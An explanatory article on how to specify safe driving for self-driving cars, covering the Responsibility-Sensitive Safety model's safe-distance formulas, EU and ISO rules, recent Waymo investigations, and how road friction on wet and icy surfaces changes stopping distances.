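# Specifying safe driving for self-driving cars: pedestrians, road conditions and traffic law

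## What a safety specification for a self-driving car has to say

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions. A safety specification states exactly which behaviour counts as safe, given stated assumptions about the car's surroundings. Engineers need one to design the system and testers to decide whether it passes. Any proof that a car drives safely is relative to a specification, which may be good or bad.

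Human drivers manage without a safety specification. They learn some rules, pass a test on real roads and then rely on judgement, and courts assess their driving with words like "careful" and "reasonable". Regulators have written many of their requirements for machines in similar language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the system to drive at "safe speeds" and keep "appropriate distances" from other road users. A draft United Nations regulation would require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. These demands are sensible, but a computer cannot evaluate a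 word like "appropriate" until somebody replaces it with numbers and conditions.

### Sensing, planning and acting

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of how a car must drive to avoid causing a collision. The paper, written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, divides the work of an automated driving system into three stages. Sensing detects what is around the car. Planning, also called driving policy, determines what the car should do, such as change lanes, overtake or wait. Acting turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. So a car may hit a pedestrian because it failed to detect her, because it detected her but the planning software did not call for slowing down, or because the brakes delivered less than the software commanded.

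Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set acting aside as a problem that control theory has largely solved. They think sensing can be tested on stored data: engineers run the software over recordings in which they know where every object really was, and count the misses. Planning is harder to test this way because other people respond to what the car does. If a recording shows a pedestrian waiting at the kerb while the car goes by, engineers can't use it to see what would have happened had the car slowed. She might have stepped out. Driving on real roads does show how people respond, but by the paper's estimate, a car would need some thirty billion miles to show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Their alternative was to define a safe decision and check the planner against that definition.

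European law divides the driving task differently. The 2022 regulation separated operational functions, which operate over milliseconds, from tactical ones, which operate over seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it and removed the time scales. Operational functions are now the small corrections that keep the car in its lane or maintain a gap, plus immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Tactical functions include perceiving the surroundings, deciding on manoeuvres and choosing the proper speed. The distinction is useful for pedestrian safety because braking hard when someone steps out is operational, while approaching slowly enough for the brakes to suffice is tactical. A specification that covered only the braking would leave out most of what careful drivers do.

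### Broken parts and bad decisions

A self-driving car can crash even when nothing is broken, if its driving logic is bad. The car industry's long-standing standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add nominal safety, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software work without error.

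They complained in 2017 that no standard covered nominal safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) has since published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers nominal safety and also sensors that work as built but misread a scene. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe and deals with departures from it, but ISO 21448 does not rely on that assumption. It uses the term "insufficiency of specification" for the fault that matters most here. In one of its examples, a cruise control has an incomplete rule for following distance, so the car gets too close to the one in front. In another, a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. ISO 21448 provides a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on measures, but the developer still has to write down the intended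 behaviour.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a fault lies in a car's hardware, its programming or its specification, as a current American case shows. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to fix software that could let them pass school buses with flashing red lights after first slowing or stopping. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has now opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.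 The article mentions no failed sensor or brake, and the cars' slowing suggests they had detected the bus. NHTSA still has to find out whether they then passed it because of a programming error or a gap in the specified behaviour.

### Why the rule cannot be "never be in a collision"

A safety specification cannot simply require that the car never be in a collision, because a car in traffic cannot always guarantee that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a car on a highway with other cars close on every side. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. The car in the middle has no such action, because whatever it does, one of its neighbours can still drive into it and it has no gap to escape through. A rule against getting boxed in would not help, because this situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and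 a car following the rule could not go out on the road. Pedestrians also make absolute safety impossible, since someone on a narrow pavement can always step in front of a passing car too late for it to stop.

The demand therefore has to be weaker. RSS requires that a car never cause an accident and that it drive carefully enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. This follows the duty of care in tort law (the law of civil wrongs), which requires anyone whose actions could harm others to take reasonable care. Drivers meet this duty by preparing for a reasonable worst case, not the worst imaginable one. For example, they expect that the car ahead may brake hard. If they prepared for it to brake with unlimited force, they would have to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and normal traffic would be impossible.

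The RSS paper builds its mathematics on five rules of common sense:

- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way (the priority of one road user over another where their paths cross) as something others give, never as something to take.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The last of these prevents "never cause" from allowing the car to hit people who are in the wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want any such reading of the law to match how people understand it, to allow rigorous proof, and to leave the car useful. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed would satisfy one reading of the duty to be careful, but in most places it would block traffic.

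This brings blame into the specification, which is awkward because courts assign blame afterwards, on the facts of the case. Under RSS, a road user who stays within the model's assumptions and responds as it requires has not caused the crash. This works well for two cars in a lane. It works less well for a six-year-old who runs into the road, because few people would conclude that a driver owes her less care because she broke an assumption. The relevant clause of the 2022 EU regulation is based on foreseeability rather than fault. The system must avoid "reasonably foreseeable" collisions, and its strategy for doing so should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are.

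### The conditions a system is designed for

Every safety specification applies only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of this domain. The system must detect rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings, the type of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. It must also detect in advance that it is going to leave its domain. When it reaches the boundary, it must stop the car in the safest possible place, normally aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

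A manufacturer that does not want to specify driving on ice can therefore leave ice out. But the car must then detect an icy road early enough to stop, and a road can freeze under a clear sky. The EU's list does not name grip, though it is open-ended. Simon Burton, writing as Bosch's director of vehicle systems safety in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), warned that each added restriction can bring its own complexity and causes of failure, such as the need to measure lighting conditions continuously. He still recommended starting with a narrow domain and widening it as confidence grows, because traffic is an "open context", an environment that nobody can describe completely in advance, so any finite list of safety requirements may lack something that matters.

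The EU regulation distinguishes three kinds of situation within the domain. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, such as a person waiting to cross (this use of "nominal" is unrelated to the RSS paper's "nominal safety"). Critical scenarios require emergency action. Failure scenarios begin with a fault in the car. A specification of safe driving mainly concerns the first two.

### What data about pedestrians, roads and law supply

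Data on pedestrian behaviour show how fast people walk and run, how abruptly they set off, and how far from a marked crossing they step into the road. The specification's author has to use these data to draw a boundary around reasonably foreseeable behaviour, the range of movements by others that a safe car must be prepared for. If the boundary is too tight, the car will hit people who did nothing unusual, but a boundary that is too loose will make it crawl past every occupied pavement.

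A car cannot slow as quickly on a wet or icy road as on a dry one, because its tyres have less grip. With half the grip, the braking distance doubles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the numbers in their model can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and Burton wanted formal rules adjusted for the longer braking distance on wet roads.

Traffic law sets the duties road users have to each other. When the paths of a car and a pedestrian cross, physics shows that one of them must wait, and the law usually determines which. The law also sets speed limits and rules about signalling. These rules vary by country, and the EU regulation requires a car to comply with the traffic rules of the country in which it is driving. The same vehicle on the same kind of street can therefore need a different specification in the next country.

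### The example street

Take a two-lane street with a speed limit of 50 km/h, which is just under 14 metres per second. A zebra crossing without traffic lights runs across it. Beside the street, close to the crossing, stands a parked van that hides part of the pavement from an approaching car's sensors (engineers call this an occlusion). The surface may be dry, wet or icy. In plain words, a safe car should do the following on this example street:

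> Approach the crossing slowly enough to stop in time, on the current road surface, for anyone who might reasonably step out, including from behind the van. Give way to anyone who is on the crossing or about to use it. Otherwise drive on without needless delay.

Most drivers would agree with that. Almost every phrase in it leaves something open.

| Phrase | Quantities to fix | Judgements to make |
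|---|---|---|
| "can stop in time" | the delay before the car starts to brake; the braking rate; the gap that must remain | whether to count on full emergency braking, or only on braking that the driver behind can match |
| "on the surface as it is" | the grip at this moment and the error in its estimate | how pessimistic to be when the estimate is poor; whether to drive on ice at all |
| "anyone who might reasonably step out" | walking and running speeds; how suddenly people set off | whether a distracted adult or a running child falls within "reasonably" |
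| "from behind the van" | how much pavement the van hides | whether to assume that somebody is there |
| "about to use it" | distance from the kerb; direction and speed of movement | what shows that a person means to cross |
| "give way" | how early and how strongly to slow down | whether slowing is enough, and when the car may go again |
| "without needless delay" | how long to wait for a person who stands still | how much delay a small gain in safety is worth |

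Federal regulators are now investigating a crash on a real street much like this one. On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard hit the child. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. It said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo also said that in its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

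Even if Waymo's figures are right, they cover only how well the car braked after it detected the child. NHTSA opened its investigation to determine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which includes whether 17 mph was too fast. The agency also expects to examine how the system is intended to behave around schools, so the investigation covers the specification as well as the car's driving.

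Nobody has settled who should fill in the table. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix the numbers in their model, because each number is an assumption that a driver may make about other people. The EU regulation instead has the manufacturer define the criteria for acceptable risk, using accident data and the record of competent, careful human drivers where possible. An approval authority then assesses the result. The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, whereas ISO calls a risk unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. Two manufacturers could design their cars to approach the same zebra crossing at different speeds, and each could justify its choice with a specification.

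## Safe distance and the duty to respond

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" behind another vehicle to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, asked how large that distance is in metres. He noted that another research team had assumed 5 metres when it verified a controller, with no guarantee that 5 metres is safe. RSS calculates the distance from the two cars' speeds and a few assumptions about braking. It also specifies what a car must do once the gap is too small.

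### The gap behind another car

The simplest case is two cars in one lane, both moving forwards. In the worst reasonable case, the front car brakes as hard as anyone should expect. The rear car needs a moment to react and may even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps only moderately. The safe distance is the gap at which the two cars would come to rest just short of touching. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive this formula for it:

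$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the braking rate that the rear car guarantees after that.
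- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.
- The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. This happens when the front car is much faster than the rear one.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

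Suppose two cars are driving along the example street at its limit of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. For illustration, assume that the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 or more, while the front car brakes at 8 at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 7.2 metres and speeds up to 14.9 metres per second before it brakes. It then needs almost 28 metres to stop, for a total of 35 metres. The front car stops within 12 metres, so the safe distance is about 23 metres. If the object ahead is stationary, the safe distance is the full 35 metres.

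At this speed, a car covers 23 metres in about 1.6 seconds. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) compares the formula with the advice to learner drivers to leave a gap of two to three seconds. That gap would be 28 to 42 metres, so with these values an RSS car would follow more closely than learners are advised to.

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, which works only if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Then, once the two speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Rizaldi found that, without this condition, the cars can collide while both are still moving, even if the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. For example, if the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car is travelling at 12 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s²,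 both starting at the same moment, the rear car needs 25 metres to stop and the front car needs 18. A gap of 7.5 metres therefore looks sufficient. But the rear car would gain 8 metres on the front car in the first two seconds, so they collide before then.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest setting a higher guaranteed braking rate for self-driving cars, because they can brake more effectively than a typical human. If that rate exceeded the rate assumed for the car in front, the simple formula would no longer guarantee a safe distance. Rizaldi's version covers this case, and he checked his proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

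### The proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation between two cars in a lane is dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than the safe distance. "Dangerous" is a technical term here, since drivers in dense traffic are often in such situations without incident. When a situation becomes dangerous, the rear car must make the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is stationary, it must not set off while the gap is too small. The front car must never brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

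Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which always responds in this way never hits the car in front. The proof is by induction, which means that it shows that the drive starts safely and that each safe moment leads to another without a crash in between:

1. A parked car has not hit anyone from behind, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. So the drive begins in a safe situation.
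2. From any safe moment, there are two possibilities. If the gap stays safe for the rest of the drive, there is no crash, because two cars cannot touch without first getting too close. Otherwise there is a first moment when the gap becomes too small.
3. At that moment the gap is still just large enough for the worst case in the formula. The car now makes the proper response, which is exactly the behaviour that the formula allows for. So it does not hit the front car, whether that car brakes at $b_{\max}$ or less.
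4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before it sets off. Either way the car is back in a safe situation, and the argument repeats from step 2.

The proof covers a drive of any length, and the car never has to predict traffic more than a few seconds ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS this way because a rule that permitted "butterfly effects", where a harmless-looking action leads to a crash much later, would be very hard to verify.

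The proof also depends on the car detecting what is in front of it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee that the rear car will keep its distance if its sensors miss the car ahead.

### One pair of cars at a time

A car on a busy road has several neighbours, and under RSS it works out its duty to each one separately. Each duty sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and a negative limit means the car must brake. The car obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others. This takes little computation, since doubling the number of neighbours only doubles the number of checks.

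The software can check each vehicle separately because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that don't conflict. They consider a rule that would also require a front car to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind. Under that rule, a car caught between a tailgater and a braking car would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to analyze all the vehicles together, which takes more computing power and needs a different kind of proof.

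RSS avoids the conflict by requiring very little of the front car. With the values from the example, a car in the middle of a queue may have to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more because of the car ahead, and it must not brake harder than 8 because of the car behind. Any rate between 4 and 8 satisfies both duties. If every car on a road meets its duties in every pair, there are no collisions, a result the paper calls "utopia".

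The rule against reckless cutting in also requires a safe sideways distance. The distance is safe if a small margin would remain after both cars drifted towards each other for the response time and then braked their sideways movement. The margin allows for the slight weaving that every car does. The situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because they cannot collide otherwise.

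The proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if the gap ahead of the rear car gets too short, that car has to brake. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts toward the other, it has to stop moving sideways. This distinguishes a tailgater from a driver who was cut off, even though both hit the car in front.

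Two cars that meet head-on in one lane must both brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. The safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the example's values and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that is 70 metres.

### Right of way at a junction

The rules for a single road give absurd results where two roads meet. One example is a T-junction where the side road has a stop sign. Relative to the main road, a car coming up the side road is moving sideways into the lane at high speed. Under these rules, drivers on the main road would have to slow down for every such car, even though they have priority.

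Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add priority to the definition of a safe distance. The distance is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it reaches the main road, even if it accelerates during its response time. With the example's values, a car travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) on the side road needs just over 7 metres. As long as it is further away than that, drivers on the main road can carry on normally. If it comes closer without slowing, the situation is dangerous and the car on the side road has to brake.

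The distance is also safe if one car is already ahead at the junction and the other has room to brake behind it. A driver on the side road can therefore pull out in front of traffic that is far enough away. Without this rule, nobody could join a busy main road. The distance is safe too if the two cars could not be at the crossing point at the same time.

The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" follows from these definitions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate it with a car stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. Another car approaches on green, which gives its route priority, but it has to brake because the stuck car is already ahead of it and there is enough room to brake. In Mobileye's example, a self-driving car has the right of way "on paper" but still has to respond when another driver runs a stop sign.

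### The duty to evade

If everyone responds properly, there are no crashes, but some drivers won't. RSS therefore adds a duty for a car whose neighbour has failed to respond as required. The car predicts the other vehicle's path by assuming that the vehicle keeps its current acceleration (or deceleration, until it stops). If the car can find a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and leads back to a safe situation, it must carry it out.

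The car must begin the evasive manoeuvre in a way that respects its duties to everyone else, so that it doesn't cause a second crash. It also must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$, because the car behind relies on that limit. But it may have to brake much harder than $b_{\min}$. Suppose another car pulls out of a driveway 25 metres ahead and stops in the lane. A car travelling at 13.9 metres per second that starts braking after half a second, at only 4 metres per second squared, would hit it at about 25 km/h. At 8 metres per second squared, it would stop with 6 metres to spare. So the duty to evade requires the harder braking, although the ordinary proper response does not.

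Mobileye has not been consistent about whether the car may break traffic rules to avoid a crash. In 2019 the company wrote that the car must avoid a crash if it can do so "safely and legally". Its product page on RSS says that swerving into the next lane may violate rules about lane lines or shoulders, but that avoiding the crash takes priority. The paper calls its evasive manoeuvres "legal", but only in the sense that they respect the limits set by RSS.

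### Responsibility and the person who gets hit

Mobileye develops driving systems, so it has an interest in how a model assigns responsibility. Under RSS, a car that always makes the proper response is never responsible for a crash, however badly someone is hurt. One might therefore suspect that RSS protects the manufacturer more than it protects the person the car hits.

The paper contains a case that supports this suspicion. A car follows another along a highway at a safe distance. The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, but the following car has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that the following car is not responsible, because it could assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision, so nobody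 is clearly responsible for the crash.

They defend this outcome by pointing to how people drive. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, and highway drivers often follow the car ahead much more closely than that. If a self-driving car had to assume that every car ahead might be hiding a stopped vehicle, it could not drive normally.

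They answer the suspicion more broadly by arguing that RSS has to agree with how people interpret the duty of care, and that it requires more than avoiding blame. A car with the right of way must still brake for someone who fails to yield, and a car must avoid a crash if it can, even when the crash would be someone else's fault. The "utopia" result also means that assigning responsibility helps prevent crashes, since a crash happens only if at least one road user has broken a rule.

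This answers only part of the objection. The duty to evade does offer protection, but it begins when the situation is already dangerous. Before that, the model often allows a car to drive at normal speed past people who have no right to enter its path. The paper gives the example of pedestrians waiting at a red light. The "utopia" result is also less reassuring on a real road, where human drivers don't know what $b_{\max}$ is.

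A driver might brake at 10 metres per second squared because a child has run into the road, which exceeds the maximum $b_{\max}$ of 8 assumed in the example. If a self-driving car 23 metres behind hits her car, she is the one who broke the model's rule. The self-driving car would still have been required to brake harder than usual if that could prevent the crash, but most people would be surprised to hear that she was responsible. How often this happens depends on the value of $b_{\max}$, so it matters a great deal who chooses it.

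### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of values as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. The model is more sound if its assumptions cover more of what happens on real roads, and more useful if the car can keep up with traffic. The table shows how changing one value at a time affects the safe distance in the example.

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Gap in seconds |
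|---|---|---|
| None | 23 m | 1.6 |
| The front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 25 m | 1.8 |
| The front car may stop dead | 35 m | 2.5 |
| The response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 34 m | 2.5 |
| The rear car guarantees braking at 6 instead of 4 | 14 m | 1.0 |

Allowing for a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² adds only 2 metres to the following distance, and would cover the driver who braked for the child. To allow for a front car that stops dead, the car would have to leave 35 metres. On a busy street other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the car would have to fall back each time. The risk in the last row is that a manufacturer can get a much shorter following distance by promising harder braking, and the car may be unable to brake that hard on a slippery road.

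A lower $b_{\max}$ allows a car to follow more closely and moves responsibility for some rear-end crashes to the driver in front. Manufacturers would so have a conflict of interest if they set the values, which is one more reason to let regulators set them, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want.

Another option is to take the values from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting how other road users will move, infers limits on acceleration and braking from vehicles' past trajectories, partly to make RSS less cautious. Values fitted this way reflect how people really drive, so if most drivers on a road follow too closely, the values will make that look acceptable. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites calibration studies which found that values matching average human driving can be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones.

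Mobileye says several organisations have adopted RSS in some form. The Chinese technology company Baidu built it into its Apollo driving platform and added an open-source implementation in 2019. The China ITS Industry Alliance, a standards body, approved a standard that uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. Mobileye also lists IEEE 2846, an engineering association's standard on safety considerations in automated decision-making. These organisations have adopted the concepts and formulas, but Mobileye's accounts include no example of a regulator fixing the values used in the formulas.

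### Reachable sets and other definitions of safety

One can use reachable sets to define safety without deciding who is responsible. A road user's reachable set contains every place it could be at a given time, based on its present position and speed and a limit on its acceleration. A planned path is safe if the self-driving car never enters a place that another road user could have reached by then. Rizaldi's thesis includes a method for predicting the space other vehicles may occupy, and he proved the method correct in Isabelle.

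These sets grow very quickly. If a car is moving at 13.9 metres per second and can accelerate by up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction, its position after one second lies within a circle with a radius of 4 metres. The radius is 16 metres after two seconds and 36 metres after three, which is more than the width of the whole example street. A self-driving car that had to stay out of such circles could plan only a short way ahead, and each plan would have to end safely, for example with a stop.

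Engineers can shrink the sets by assuming that other cars stay in their lanes and don't reverse, but then, as in RSS, they have to decide which behaviour is reasonable to expect. Unlike RSS, reachable sets have the advantage of needing no rules about who must give way. In RSS, however, those rules let the car respond to each dangerous situation as it arises, without checking every possible future position of everyone nearby.

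The two approaches overlap in places without lanes. For car parks, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out the paths each car could take if it braked and those it could take if it carried on. The distance is safe if both cars can brake without their possible paths meeting.

RSS also draws a sharp line between safe and dangerous, whereas human drivers usually brake progressively harder as a gap closes. For this reason, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a different model, called FSM, which increases its braking gradually. FSM also implements the standard of a competent and careful driver from UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. The researchers generate a conflict between two cars, then replay it with FSM controlling the speed of the car under test. They use RSS only to check whether the verdict depends on the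 choice of model.

### RSS in recent research

Recent researchers mostly treat RSS as a starting point and adapt it to their own purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates difficult situations for testing self-driving cars, looking for those that a car could physically survive but that its software fails to handle. The paper describes the caution built into RSS as desirable on real roads but a hindrance in this search, so it replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits.

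*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to cars that hand over some driving functions to remote computers. A slow connection adds to the response time, which increases the safe distance given by the formula. In the example, every extra tenth of a second adds about 2.2 metres.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the fixed values matter. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car followed another at 40 to 90 km/h until the front car braked hard to a stop. The controller had to keep within limits based on RSS. In one version, the limits were always set for a dry road and a clear view. In the other, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and answers in text) assessed the road surface and visibility from the front camera's image every two seconds, and the software adjusted the limits to match.

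| Condition | No RSS-based limits | Limits fixed for a dry road | Limits adjusted to conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wet road, heavy rain at night | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Snow, clear night | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| All 54 runs | 52% | 81% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. The fixed limits worked much better than no limits, even on snow. When they failed, the car usually had enough room to stop behind the other car but left its lane because it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed.

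The perfect score for the adjusted limits is limited evidence of how well they would work on real roads. The 54 runs were 18 situations repeated three times each, and the researchers had trained the vision-language model on images from the same simulator. It recognised the conditions correctly in 98.3 per cent of the test images, but patchy ice or dirty snow on real roads would make this much harder. The result for the fixed limits is more informative, because it shows that a car can keep a sufficient following distance and still lose control when its specification is wrong about the road surface.

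## Road and weather conditions as part of the specification

The safe-distance formula accounts for the road surface only through its braking rates, because a car cannot guarantee braking at 4 metres per second squared unless the road provides enough grip. Anyone who writes a fixed braking rate into a specification is therefore assuming that the road has enough grip to achieve it.

### Friction and stopping distance

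The friction coefficient, $\mu$ (mu), is the largest force that a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the weight pressing the tyre onto it. With a coefficient of 0.7, a tyre carrying 4,000 newtons can exert a braking force of at most 2,800 newtons. A heavier car presses its tyres down harder but also needs more force to slow down, so its mass doesn't affect its maximum deceleration. On a level road, this maximum is $\mu g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

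For a stationary obstacle, the front car's term drops out of the formula. The stopping distance for a car that brakes as hard as the road allows is then

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2\mu g}$$

The table applies this to the example street. As before, the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time.

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Hardest braking | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed for a stop within 35 m |
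|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | about 0.7 | 7 m/s² | 23 m | 65 km/h |
| Wet | about 0.4 | 4 m/s² | 35 m | 50 km/h |
| Ice | about 0.1 | 1 m/s² | 118 m | 25 km/h |

These coefficients are round illustrative values, and real roads vary a lot around them. If a car plans for a wet road but meets ice, and begins to respond 35 metres from the obstacle, it can still be travelling at about 46 km/h when it gets there.

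The ice row is slightly inconsistent because it assumes an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which a tyre that can brake at only 1 can't provide. With the acceleration also set to 1, the stopping distance falls to 111 metres and the permissible speed rises to 27 km/h. The error makes the result more cautious here, but an engineer who changes one value for the weather has to check the others.

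A 5 per cent downhill gradient reduces a car's deceleration under braking by about 0.5 metres per second squared, which hardly matters on a dry road but is half the deceleration available on ice. Bends also reduce braking, because tyres use the same grip for steering and braking. At 25 km/h, a bend with a radius of 50 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 0.96 metres per second squared. On ice that leaves almost no grip for braking, so the 25 km/h in the table is safe only on a straight road.

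Ice can affect both the self-driving car and the car it is following. If both can brake at exactly 1 m/s², the safe distance at 50 km/h is only 22 metres, because the front car also takes nearly 100 metres to stop. But if the front car has winter tyres and can brake at 2 m/s², the safe distance rises to 70 metres. The car behind can't measure the front car's grip, so a cautious specification would lower the braking rate the car guarantees for itself and leave the rate it expects from others at the dry-road value of 8 m/s². Few drivers would leave the resulting gap of 106 metres.

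### What a car can know about its grip

An automated driving system can estimate friction from its own wheels. A braking wheel turns slightly slower than it would rolling freely, and engineers call the relative difference slip. As slip increases, the braking force rises to a peak and then usually falls as the wheel approaches locking. The height of the peak gives the friction coefficient.

The first part of that curve looks much the same on dry and wet asphalt. Gentle driving uses so little of the available grip that it gives little information about the limit. Researchers have tried to detect the difference during ordinary driving, but the signal is small, and tyre wear, pressure and temperature also affect it. Hard braking gives a better measurement, but by then the car has few options left. The measurement also applies only to the road under the tyres, and the surface at the crossing may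 be different.

Cameras can assess the road ahead. Researchers train image classifiers on large sets of road-surface photographs with labels such as dry, wet, snowy and icy. The formula requires a number rather than a category, and "wet" covers everything from a damp road with nearly normal grip to a film of water over worn asphalt. Clear ice on dark asphalt can also look like a wet road, and in the table, mistaking one for the other produces an error of 83 metres.

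Even an accurate classifier makes mistakes often enough to matter. Yang and colleagues' model, which checked conditions every two seconds, was right on 98.3 per cent of its simulated test images. At that rate, evenly spread errors would occur about once every two minutes. They would more likely cluster on surfaces that are hard to tell apart, so a car might drive for weeks without an error and then make several on one partly frozen street.

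The effect of an error in the friction coefficient also depends on the surface, because the coefficient is in the denominator of the braking-distance formula. Suppose the software overestimates the coefficient by 0.1 when the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs about 2 metres more than planned to stop if the true value is 0.7, but 57 metres more if it is 0.1. A developer who reports only the average error of a friction estimator therefore hasn't shown that it is good enough for winter.

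The car should therefore plan with the low end of the estimate. If the software estimates the friction coefficient at 0.3, give or take 0.1, the stopping distance is 45 metres at 0.3 and 64 metres at 0.2. Planning for 0.2 means the car would have to drive more slowly to stay within the available distance, although the road would usually have more grip than assumed. A more precise estimator would let the car drive faster at the same level of safety, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to improve the estimator.

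### Weather feeds, maps and notices of roadworks

Some information has to come from outside the car. Weather services can report heavy rain or frost across a district, and roadside stations measure the surface temperature at particular points. Neither source shows whether the bridge 200 metres ahead has frozen, and bridges often freeze before the road on either side. These data are too coarse for choosing a braking distance, but they are more useful to a fleet operator deciding whether to send cars out.

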